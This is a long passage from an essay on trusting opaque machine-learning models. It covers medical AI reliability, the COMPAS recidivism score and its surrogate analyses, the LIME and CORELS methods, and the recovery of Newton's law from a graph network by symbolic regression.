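A trial supports the use of a drug in patients like those who took part. Human biology doesn't change much between two hospitals in the same city, so doctors in one can usually rely on a trial from the other. Grote's main objection to London's argument is that results for learned models often don't carry over in this way. A model's accuracy can depend on the make of camera, the way a hospital labels its data or the mix of patients it treats. A network for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert eye doctors during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

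Durán reports a similar problem with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It apparently succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán responds that a model may be reliable only locally. This keeps the theory intact but makes it much less convenient, because each new hospital has to check whether the model is reliable there.

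Doctors also understand lithium better than the argument implies. They don't know how it steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body. They can predict that it will build up to dangerous levels in a patient whose kidneys are failing, so they use blood tests to watch for this. Their partial knowledge of the mechanism helps them identify patients to whom the trial results may not apply. Users of an opaque model can also monitor its results, but they may not know which cases to worry about.

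Rare failures are a problem for drugs and models alike. By the rule of three, researchers would need a trial with 300,000 patients and no deaths to show that a drug kills fewer than about one in 100,000. Regulators therefore collect reports after a drug goes on sale, so they learn about the rarest side effects only after patients have suffered them.

Model testers have a big advantage here because they can run the model on millions of stored or artificial cases without putting anyone at risk. But they still have to include the right cases. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway.

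### Fifty networks with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed that models can do equally well on a held-out test but behave differently in later use. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such models.

In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 fifty times on the same large collection of photographs. They changed only the random seed, which determines chance features of training such as the initial weights. On ordinary test photographs, the networks had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, so their scores gave no good reason to choose one over another.

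The researchers then used stress tests, which deliberately change the inputs. When they made the photographs coarsely pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, 24 times as large as before. A network one standard deviation above the average was right about 22% of the time, and one equally far below was right about 17%. When they altered the brightness instead, average accuracy was 60.7% and the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

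A likely explanation is that ordinary photographs contain several clues to the right answer, such as an object's outline and its fine texture. A network can score well with different mixtures of these clues, and which mixture it learns depends partly on chance. Pixelation destroys some clues and leaves others. In the same study, networks that examined photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern. They were about equally accurate on images from familiar types of camera, but differed more on images from a type missing from the training data.

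These networks are old now, and newer ones cope much better with degraded images. The study still makes it hard for reliabilists to say what the reliable "process" is. If it is the training procedure, its past successes are weak evidence of how the next network will handle unfamiliar inputs. If it is the individual network, a developer who retrains it has a new process with no track record. A drug company doesn't face this problem in the same form, because two batches of aspirin contain the same molecule.

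### Better-aimed tests

A reliabilist can reply that D'Amour and colleagues found these differences by testing, and didn't need to understand any of the fifty networks to see which ones performed best on pixelated images. A clinic with an unusual camera should test the candidates on images from that camera and choose accordingly. London had already recommended that developers look for conditions that make a model inaccurate, and that hospitals keep checking the model after they start using it.

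Shen adds that testers should assume a model has learned shortcuts until they have evidence that it hasn't. Developers can also build some guarantees into a model. For instance, if the order of the inputs shouldn't matter, they can choose a design whose output is the same for any order. They then know this holds for every possible input without having to interpret the trained weights.

This is a good reply for changes that people can foresee and reproduce. For other changes, more testing helps only if the testers happen to try the right thing, and some knowledge of what the model relies on can suggest what to try. If a tester knows that a network uses the text on X-rays, they can cover the text and run the network again. The explanation itself also needs checking. Grote describes experiments on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network. Some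 methods produced much the same map for a trained network as for an untrained one with random weights, so the map can't have revealed much about what the trained network had learned.

### Grote's conditional defence of readable models

Grote thinks the most promising approach in medicine is to build models that are interpretable from the start. Grote defends this approach conditionally and distinguishes two versions of it. The strong version uses only simple models, such as small decision trees. Grote doubts that these can match the best neural networks at tasks like reading medical images. The moderate version keeps a neural network but builds in a part that people can follow.

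The main example is a network that Barnett and colleagues built in 2021 to judge whether a lump on a mammogram is cancerous. It compares the suspicious area with typical examples it learned from earlier images. Radiologists had marked the edges of the lumps in some of the training images, and the training procedure penalized the network for relying on irrelevant parts of the picture. A doctor can see which area the network used and which examples it found similar. The radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, and the network's was about seven points lower.

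Grote admits that the study doesn't show how much accuracy the readable design loses compared with an unrestricted network, or whether it helps doctors make fewer mistakes. He would still choose a model that works steadily across hospitals over one that excels in some conditions and fails badly in others. Most doctors would probably agree, but the choice assumes that the readable model is the steadier one. That has to be tested by running both models in several hospitals, so Grote's case for readability depends on the kind of evidence that London asked for.

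### The person who uses the output

Buijsman objects that an accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision. In one experiment, people who tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews on their own were right 55.5% of the time. Others had help from an AI system that was 86% accurate, but they were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the system. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those helped by a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and made worse decisions than those whose system was 75% accurate.

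These results count heavily against judging a medical model by its accuracy alone, but much less against London, who wanted trials that measured patient outcomes. Such a trial tests the doctor and the model together, so it would detect doctors who ignored good advice or stopped paying attention. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, its outcomes give no reason to object to it. Buijsman also acknowledges that the evidence that explanations would help is limited, although a few studies found that explanations designed to make an answer easier to check reduced overreliance.

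Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Nobody benefits from the black box's extra accuracy if clinicians don't use it.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* raises a moral objection that doesn't concern outcomes. It argues that a reliable process may justify believing an output without giving the moral justification that some uses require. A patient who loses a place on a waiting list, for example, may be owed reasons that a doctor can state and the patient can dispute. Buijsman would require an explanation of the decision, but not necessarily of the model. An opaque system could support a doctor's work as long as the doctor could defend the final decision without appealing to the system's output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial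 Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, reaches a similar position. It finds a compelling case against letting black-box systems act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

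## A recidivism score and the simple models made to explain it

Defendants, like patients, may be owed reasons for decisions that depend on a model. In some American courts, judges who decide on bail or parole see a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. Outsiders have therefore fitted simple models to the scores to learn how COMPAS treats people. Two groups used largely the same records but disagreed about the role of race in the scores.

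Northpointe collects up to 137 variables through a questionnaire. Its COMPAS software combines some of them into subscales, such as history of violence, adds terms for age, and converts the result into a score from 1 to 10, with separate scores for any new crime and for violent crime. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that experts designed COMPAS and that it would probably be readable if Northpointe published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, not because it is complicated like a neural network.

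### ProPublica's regression

The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to their later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, describes two main findings.

The first came from comparing error rates for black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, but only 28% of black defendants.

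The second came from a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. It estimated the chance that COMPAS would rate a person medium or high risk, given their race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether they later reoffended. It is a global surrogate because it predicts the COMPAS rating rather than whether the person reoffends.

The regression gave being black a weight of 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the log-odds of a higher rating are −1.526, a probability of 17.9%. For a black man who is otherwise the same, the log-odds are −1.049 and the probability is 25.9%. This probability is 45% higher, which is the source of ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. The relative difference depends on the defendant. If both men had five prior offences,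 the same weights would give probabilities of 45% and 57%, a relative difference of about 26%.

Northpointe objected to the regression, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the regression was only meant to look for a relationship between race and high scores. ProPublica did say that black defendants had higher odds of a high score that "cannot be explained by these other factors", though it did not say that race was an input to COMPAS. Its claim about the odds is stronger than a claim that a relationship exists, because it assumes that the regression represented the other factors correctly.

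### What three age groups missed

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that it had not. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which the raw score falls by the same amount for every year of age. To check the formula, they looked at the lowest scores at each age. They assumed that the inputs other than age and age at first arrest could only raise the score. The lowest scorers at each age should then be people on their first arrest with nothing else to raise their scores, so their scores should show the effect of age alone.

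These lowest scores lay on a curve, rather than the straight line they would form if the guide were right. The raw score for general crime fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The score for violent crime fell much faster up to age 22, by about 0.2 a year.

ProPublica had sorted people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. In the Broward County data, the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On the reconstructed curve, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old with the same record. The regression put both ages in the middle group, so it could not attribute this gap to age. If black defendants were younger on average within each group, the regression would have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

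These details are easy to get wrong even when the analysis is public. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote in an earlier version of the same paper that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. The final version correctly describes the three age groups.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race as an input. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly. With boosted trees, it reduced the typical error for the general score from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

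This test is too weak to rule out a moderate racial gap. If two equally large groups differ by d points on average, knowing a person's group lowers the mean squared error by d²/4. A gap of about 0.25 points would therefore produce the fall from 0.521 to 0.506. On the reconstructed curve, four years of age make roughly the same difference for a young adult. Such a racial gap might come from inputs that neither research team had. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse. One item is about how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, and the answer could be related to race even if COMPAS never uses race.

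Rudin, Wang and Coker acknowledge that they cannot verify their reconstruction without Northpointe's formula. But Northpointe's reply supported them on age. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes the company as calling the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and saying that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the score. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may therefore have been partly a result of their data.

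ProPublica's count of errors doesn't depend on the regression and still stands, but it is less clear what the count shows about COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. The rule wrongly flagged black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, and a simple model using age and prior offences had about the same racial gap as COMPAS. A gap in error rates can therefore arise even when a model doesn't use race. The gap in COMPAS still matters to the people affected, because among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher rating.

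Other critics went further. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias, and Equivant complained of "misspecified regression models" in its *Response to ProPublica*. But ProPublica had published its data and code, and Rudin and colleagues say they could not have found the flaws in its analysis without them. Nobody outside Northpointe could check COMPAS in the same way.

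### How LIME explains one prediction

ProPublica fitted one surrogate to data on thousands of people. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular method for explaining a single prediction. LIME runs the original model on many altered copies of the input, such as copies of a document with random words deleted. Like other surrogate methods, it then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the original model's outputs. The fit gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original input.

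The fitted model is the one that minimizes misfit plus complexity:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the input to explain, f is the original model, and G is the set of simple models under consideration. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is the same copy in a form that people can read, such as a list of the words it contains. L measures how poorly a simple model matches f, with copies closer to x counting for more. D measures the distance between x and z, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood around x. Ω is the penalty for complexity.

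LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from a newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing "Posting" came from the atheism group. Anyone who saw this could predict that the classifier would do badly on text from elsewhere, despite its high test score.

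But the method can also attribute a score to the wrong input. Suppose a risk score is the number of prior arrests plus the number of missed court dates. The records also include the level of police patrols where each person lives, which is not part of the score. The table shows a defendant and three similar people, with weights from the formula above for σ = 3.

| Person | Prior arrests | Missed court dates | Patrol level | Risk score | Weight |
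|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |

Suppose the complexity penalty is 0.1 per input. The true formula, arrests plus missed dates, has no misfit and uses two inputs, so its total is 0.2. A surrogate that uses only arrests has a misfit of at least 0.77, for a total of at least 0.87. The surrogate "risk equals patrol level" also has no misfit but uses only one input, so its total is 0.1, the lowest of the three.

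This surrogate matches every output in the table but gives the wrong reason for each one. If the defendant moved to a district with no patrols, the surrogate would predict 0, while the real score would stay at 3. If a court erased one of the arrests, the real score would fall to 2, while the surrogate would still predict 3. Preferring simplicity made things worse here, because using one stand-in was simpler than using the two real causes.

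The example uses the records of real people as the nearby cases, much as ProPublica did. LIME normally makes artificial cases by switching parts of the input on and off, which breaks up many such correlations. This creates a different problem, because someone has to decide what "off" means. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they covered every segment but one with that segment's average colour, which is LIME's usual method, the probability was still 77%, but when they used black, it fell to 9%. The average colours had left enough of the dog's outline for the network to recognize. LIME also generates its artificial cases at random, which adds further uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

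### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin thinks the problem applies to explanations of black boxes in general. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. An explanation that matches imperfectly is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, for example, it is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin argues that people then cannot trust the explanation or the black box.

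Algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of its shortest description, makes part of this exact. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that computes the model f exactly. Suppose an explanation g has a program shorter than K(f). If g agreed with f on every input, that program would also compute f, which would contradict the definition of K(f). So g must differ from f on at least one input.

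The theorem guarantees only a single disagreement, which might occur on an input that nobody will ever use, so we can infer little from it about how much an explanation will err. It also doesn't apply to every simplification, because the original may be much longer than it needs to be. For example, some networks have redundant parts that can be removed without changing any output. Rudin's conclusion still holds in such a case, since people could run the shorter version instead.

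The other half of the dilemma is too strong. A description that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to someone who knows which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Users of a surrogate usually don't know this, and a defendant can't tell whether the surrogate is wrong about their case.

Rudin's most important objection is that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the available records. A surrogate could therefore predict such a model's outputs fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the model never uses race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" to avoid suggesting that they describe the calculation. That would be a fair name for ProPublica's regression, which was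 much more informative about who got high scores than about why.

People can also manipulate explanations of this kind, as Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note.

### Three rules in place of the score

Rudin's remedy is to use a simple model from the start. For the Broward County data, a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this one:

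1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimizes the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The program took under a minute to find this list and prove that no other rule list built from the same conditions does better by this measure.

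According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives in Broward County. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a linear formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. Vidal and Ferry cite the same study's finding that such tools were no more accurate or fair than people without expertise. None of these predictions is very good. ProPublica calculated that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 64% of the time.

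A short list has practical advantages that an accuracy score doesn't measure. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about three-quarters of forms with 137 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. People can also see how a mistake affects the result of a short list. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole and then found an error on his COMPAS form. Because the formula was secret, he could not show that the error had changed his score.

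Rudin and colleagues value their rule list because people can criticize it, for instance by objecting that it predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man. They do not recommend that courts adopt it. In a reply to their paper, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova wrote that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model. If the police arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests will learn that pattern, and its rules may still look sensible.

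Simple models can often match complex ones. Rudin explains this using the Rashomon effect, in which many different models may fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after the Japanese film. If f* is the most accurate model of some type and L measures error, the Rashomon set contains every model f of that type for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model.

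The effect is also a reason for caution about explanations, because an input may be important in one good model and irrelevant in another. For each model that used race to predict COMPAS scores, Rudin and colleagues found one without race that was almost as accurate, so they couldn't tell from fit alone which of the two resembled COMPAS.

Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that simple models do so well on problems such as loans and criminal risk because of noise. When chance plays a large part in who is arrested again, the data can't show whether a complicated pattern is real, so a complex model has little extra to learn. Rudin and collaborators have since proved several results of this kind.

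Rudin came to this view while helping the power company Con Edison maintain New York's electricity grid. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. After Rudin switched to simple models, the company's engineers could help find mistakes in the models and the data, and the simple models became more accurate than the black boxes. This is good evidence that readability can improve accuracy when experts have time to correct a model, but the data were messy tables with columns the engineers already understood.

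Fleisher (2022) observes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that many developers find neural networks much more accurate for images, games and translation. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes making the networks themselves partly readable, as in the mammogram network that Grote discusses. Even on tabular data, a readable additive model is not always as accurate as the best black box.

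The Rashomon argument is also limited, because a simple model and a complex one with the same score in Broward County may differ elsewhere, or ten years later. The fifty image networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained were about equally accurate, yet they behaved very differently on pixelated photographs. An advantage of the simple model is that people can read its rules and ask whether they would still make sense in a new place or time.

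Rudin has proposed forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either rule would have put pressure on the company that sells COMPAS, while still allowing a neural network for tasks where no readable model is nearly as accurate.

### Surrogates as idealizations

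For those tasks, people may have to choose between an imperfect explanation and none. Fleisher defends imperfect explanations by comparing them to scientists' idealized models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It falsely treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another, yet it helps people understand why a sealed container may burst when heated. Fleisher argues that a surrogate can likewise give real understanding of a black box, even if it uses a different calculation and sometimes gives a different answer. In a talk abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher says that LIME leaves out causally unimportant information and highlights the patterns that determine the output.

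A good surrogate would do that, but the one in the patrol example did the opposite. The comparison with physics therefore can't by itself show that any particular surrogate is good.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from an opaque model, and that the more serious obstacle is "link uncertainty". Fleisher explains this as not knowing how the parts of a model relate to the features of the world that it tracks. On this view, opacity matters most when there is little independent evidence for that link.

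Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) examines why some distortions are acceptable and others are not. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. It later removed this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms. Falsehood alone can't explain why the simplification was unacceptable, because the ideal gas law is also false but is an acceptable distortion.

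A better explanation is that the Dutch simplification distorted how much each source seemed to contribute, which was what people were asking about. ProPublica's age groups had the same defect. They were good enough to show that young people get higher scores, but too coarse to answer a question about race, because race and age were correlated.

Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law will fail. The law is very accurate for air at ordinary temperatures and pressures, but less so at high pressure or near the point where a gas turns to liquid, because the size of the molecules and the forces between them then have a larger effect. A surrogate would deserve similar confidence if its users knew where it differs from the original and had checked that what it omits doesn't affect their question. The most direct check is to change one input of the original model while holding the others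 fixed. For the invented risk score, changing the patrol level once would have revealed the flaw in the surrogate. ProPublica and Rudin's group could not do this with COMPAS, because they had only the scores that Northpointe's software had already given to real people.

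## Newton's law recovered from a network trained on the solar system

Nobody outside Northpointe could compare a reconstruction of COMPAS with the real formula, but in physics people sometimes already know the right formula and can check whether simplifying a network leads to it. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a neural network on the motions of the Sun, planets and large moons, then searched for a short formula that matched one part of the network. The search produced Newton's law of gravitation, which predicted the orbits better than the network did.

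### A network with a place for force and mass

The data came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that gives the positions and velocities of bodies in the solar system. Lemos and colleagues used 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. They took values for every half hour from January 1980 to January 2013, trained the network on the first 30 years (about one orbit of Saturn) and kept the last three for validation. HORIZONS calculates positions from a model that astronomers have fitted to observations and that already includes gravity, although Lemos and colleagues describe the data as observations. The data are therefore much cleaner than a telescope's records, which made the law easier to recover.

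They used a graph network, a neural network designed for objects and the connections between them. Each body is a node and each pair of bodies is an edge, so there are 465 edges. For each edge, a small network called the edge function takes the displacement between the two bodies and one number for each body, and computes a vector with three components. The rest is fixed arithmetic:

aᵢ = (1/vᵢ) Σⱼ eᵢⱼ, with eⱼᵢ = −eᵢⱼ

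Here eᵢⱼ is the vector for the effect of body j on body i, vᵢ is the number attached to body i, and aᵢ is the predicted acceleration of body i. In Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so e corresponds to force and v to mass. The researchers fixed the Sun's number at 1. Training adjusted the other 30 numbers and the edge function until the predicted accelerations were close to the true ones.

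On the validation years, the average squared relative error in acceleration was about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of 4% or 5%. Whole orbits calculated with the network were good at first but drifted from the true ones after several months.

The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. The errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moons. Under Newton's law, a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass affects the data only through its pull on other bodies. The masses of these bodies are therefore close to unidentifiable, the statistical term for a quantity whose value the available evidence can't single out.

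### How the search trades accuracy against length

Next, Lemos and colleagues recorded the edge function's output for 500 data points they had not used in training. Each point was a random pair of bodies at a random time. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs, without fixing the formula's form in advance.

Scientists fitted formulas to data by hand long before computers. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives the examples of Kepler's third law of planetary motion and Planck's law of radiation, both of which later led to deeper theories. Cranmer's program PySR, which Lemos and colleagues used, automates the search for formulas by imitating evolution. It starts with populations of random formulas. It repeatedly picks a few, selects one that is accurate for its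 complexity, and copies it with a random change, such as replacing a multiplication sign with a plus sign. Sometimes it swaps parts between two formulas. It also occasionally simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants. By default, a formula's complexity is the number of symbols in it, so x + 3.2 has a complexity of 3.

PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. A longer formula can usually fit slightly better, so the program needs a way to decide when extra length is worthwhile. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, give its rule:

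score = ln(error of the next simpler formula / error of this formula) / (added complexity)

The table applies this rule to some results from an earlier study, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). The network in this example had learned to predict how simulated particles move in two dimensions when they attract one another with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The researchers used an older search program, eureqa, but chose formulas in the same way. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles, and m₂ is the mass of the particle doing the pulling.

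| Candidate formula | Complexity | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −34.8Δx/r² | 8 | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 10 | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 12 | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 14 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 16 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The formula with complexity 16 is selected because two extra symbols cut the error from 2.48 to 0.47. It has the form of the true law. Both Δx and Δy appear because nothing forced the network to use the same axes as the simulation. The extra constant in the last formula improves accuracy only slightly.

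The rule doesn't always work this well. For a simulation with a 1/r² force, the formula that scores highest on the same calculation, at 0.44, is −142m₂Δy/r³, which leaves out Δx. A longer formula that includes both directions scores 0.42 and has an error almost nine times smaller. Lemos and colleagues therefore advise scientists to treat the candidates as a short list for further testing.

For the solar system, PySR tested more than 100 million formulas made by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The one with the highest score was:

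**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

The vector **r** has length r, so the strength of the force falls as 1/r², as in Newton's law. The researchers then replaced the network's edge function with this formula and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

The network was necessary because a direct search would have been far too slow. If a law has two unknown parts, each with a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. A network that has learned the parts separately reduces this to two searches of a billion. Cranmer and colleagues also ran Eureqa directly on simulated data for six particles, and it found only meaningless formulas that fitted badly.

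### What the researchers built in

Lemos and colleagues write that they could recover the law only because they had built some physics into the network. They gave it Newton's second and third laws, and assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. The network received only the displacements between bodies, so its predictions could not depend on where the solar system is. They also rotated the data at random during training, to train it to treat all directions alike. They then chose a search that favours short formulas.

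They also helped the search by supplying the distance r as an input. Calculating r from the three coordinates requires a square root, which PySR could not make from the four operations it was allowed. Without this input, it could not have written Newton's law exactly.

The network and the search still had to find the rest of the law, because the setup did not require the force to depend on the product of the two masses or to fall with the square of the distance. The researchers also did not supply the gravitational constant or the masses of the planets and moons.

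The earlier simulations show how much the built-in structure matters. In the 2020 study, Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks, which pass vectors called messages along their edges. Some networks used messages with 100 components, and others used messages with only as many components as the force, two or three. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the networks predicted almost equally well, with an error of 0.047 for long messages and 0.046 for short ones. But the true force accounted for only 3% of the variation in the main components of the long messages, compared with practically all of it in the short ones. Across eight simulations, symbolic regression recovered the force law from every network with short messages and from none with unrestricted long ones.

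Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) suggest an explanation in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*. A network with long messages can send each particle's properties along the edge and work out the forces only after adding the messages together. This may work for the number of particles in the training data but fail when there are more. In their tests, networks with longer messages than necessary did become much less accurate as the number of particles grew. Tan and colleagues mention a transformer with none of this structure that learned to predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's law.

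### A better guide to the sky than to the network

PySR fitted Newton's formula to the network's outputs, not to the planets' movements. Even so, the formula followed the true orbits more closely than the network did over the three validation years. With the refitted masses, it was as accurate as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

Lemos and colleagues attribute this to the search's bias toward simple formulas. Suppose the network makes the force 4% too strong at one distance and 4% too weak at another. A formula would need extra terms to copy both errors, but a simple 1/r² curve can pass between them. This bias doesn't remove errors that follow a simple pattern. If the network made every force 4% too strong, the formula's constant would probably be 4% too large. The formula also kept the network's inaccurate masses until the researchers refitted them.

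The formula is an imperfect stand-in for the network, and it is wrong about the things a user of the network would need to know. Someone who read only the formula and then planned a space mission with the network would expect accurate orbits for years and get them for only a few months. But the researchers wanted to learn about gravity, so these differences were an advantage. They could trust the formula because it predicted the planets' movements, whether or not it matched the network.

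The formula partly describes the network's steps. The network's designers built it to compute a quantity for each pair of bodies and add up the results, as the formula does. But the steps inside the edge function are layers of weighted sums, and nobody checked whether any of them corresponds to multiplying masses or dividing by a distance. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, would call the formula a functional interpretation of the edge function rather than a mechanistic one.

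### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is a kind of compression. On this view, a person understands something if they have a compact representation of it and can use it to generate the information they need. Newton's law fits this description very well. The training data contain about 49 million position coordinates. To regenerate them closely, a person needs the formula and a little over 200 numbers: the gravitational constant, 30 masses relative to the Sun's, and the starting position and velocity of each body. The network also compresses the data, but nobody can use its thousands of weights to reason about the planets.

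There is also a statistical reason to prefer short formulas, which extends the rule of three. For 500 random cases without a disagreement, that rule gives a limit of 0.6%, but only if someone chose the formula in advance. A search that tries many formulas may find one that agrees by luck. If there are N possible formulas, the limit becomes roughly:

p = (ln N + 3)/n

With ten symbols to choose from, there are at most 10¹³ formulas that are 13 symbols long. Setting N to 10¹³ and n to 500 gives a limit of 6.6%. For formulas 40 symbols long, the limit is 19%. A short formula that fits is less likely to be a fluke because there are fewer short formulas that could fit by luck. The calculation ignores adjustable constants, which give a search more ways to fit by luck.

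Like the rule of three, this limit can't explain why a formula would work in a new setting. A formula will work there only if it captures something that stays the same. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) suggest that compact equations are more likely to reflect real relationships, but warn that an equation can fit the data well and still be physically meaningless or fail badly outside the range of the data.

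A formula's length also depends on the available symbols. Cranmer notes that a dilogarithm, a special function, may look ordinary to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids. PySR therefore lets users decide what counts as complex. This seems right if the aim is to help a particular scientist understand the result, but it means that whether a formula counts as short depends partly on what that scientist finds familiar.

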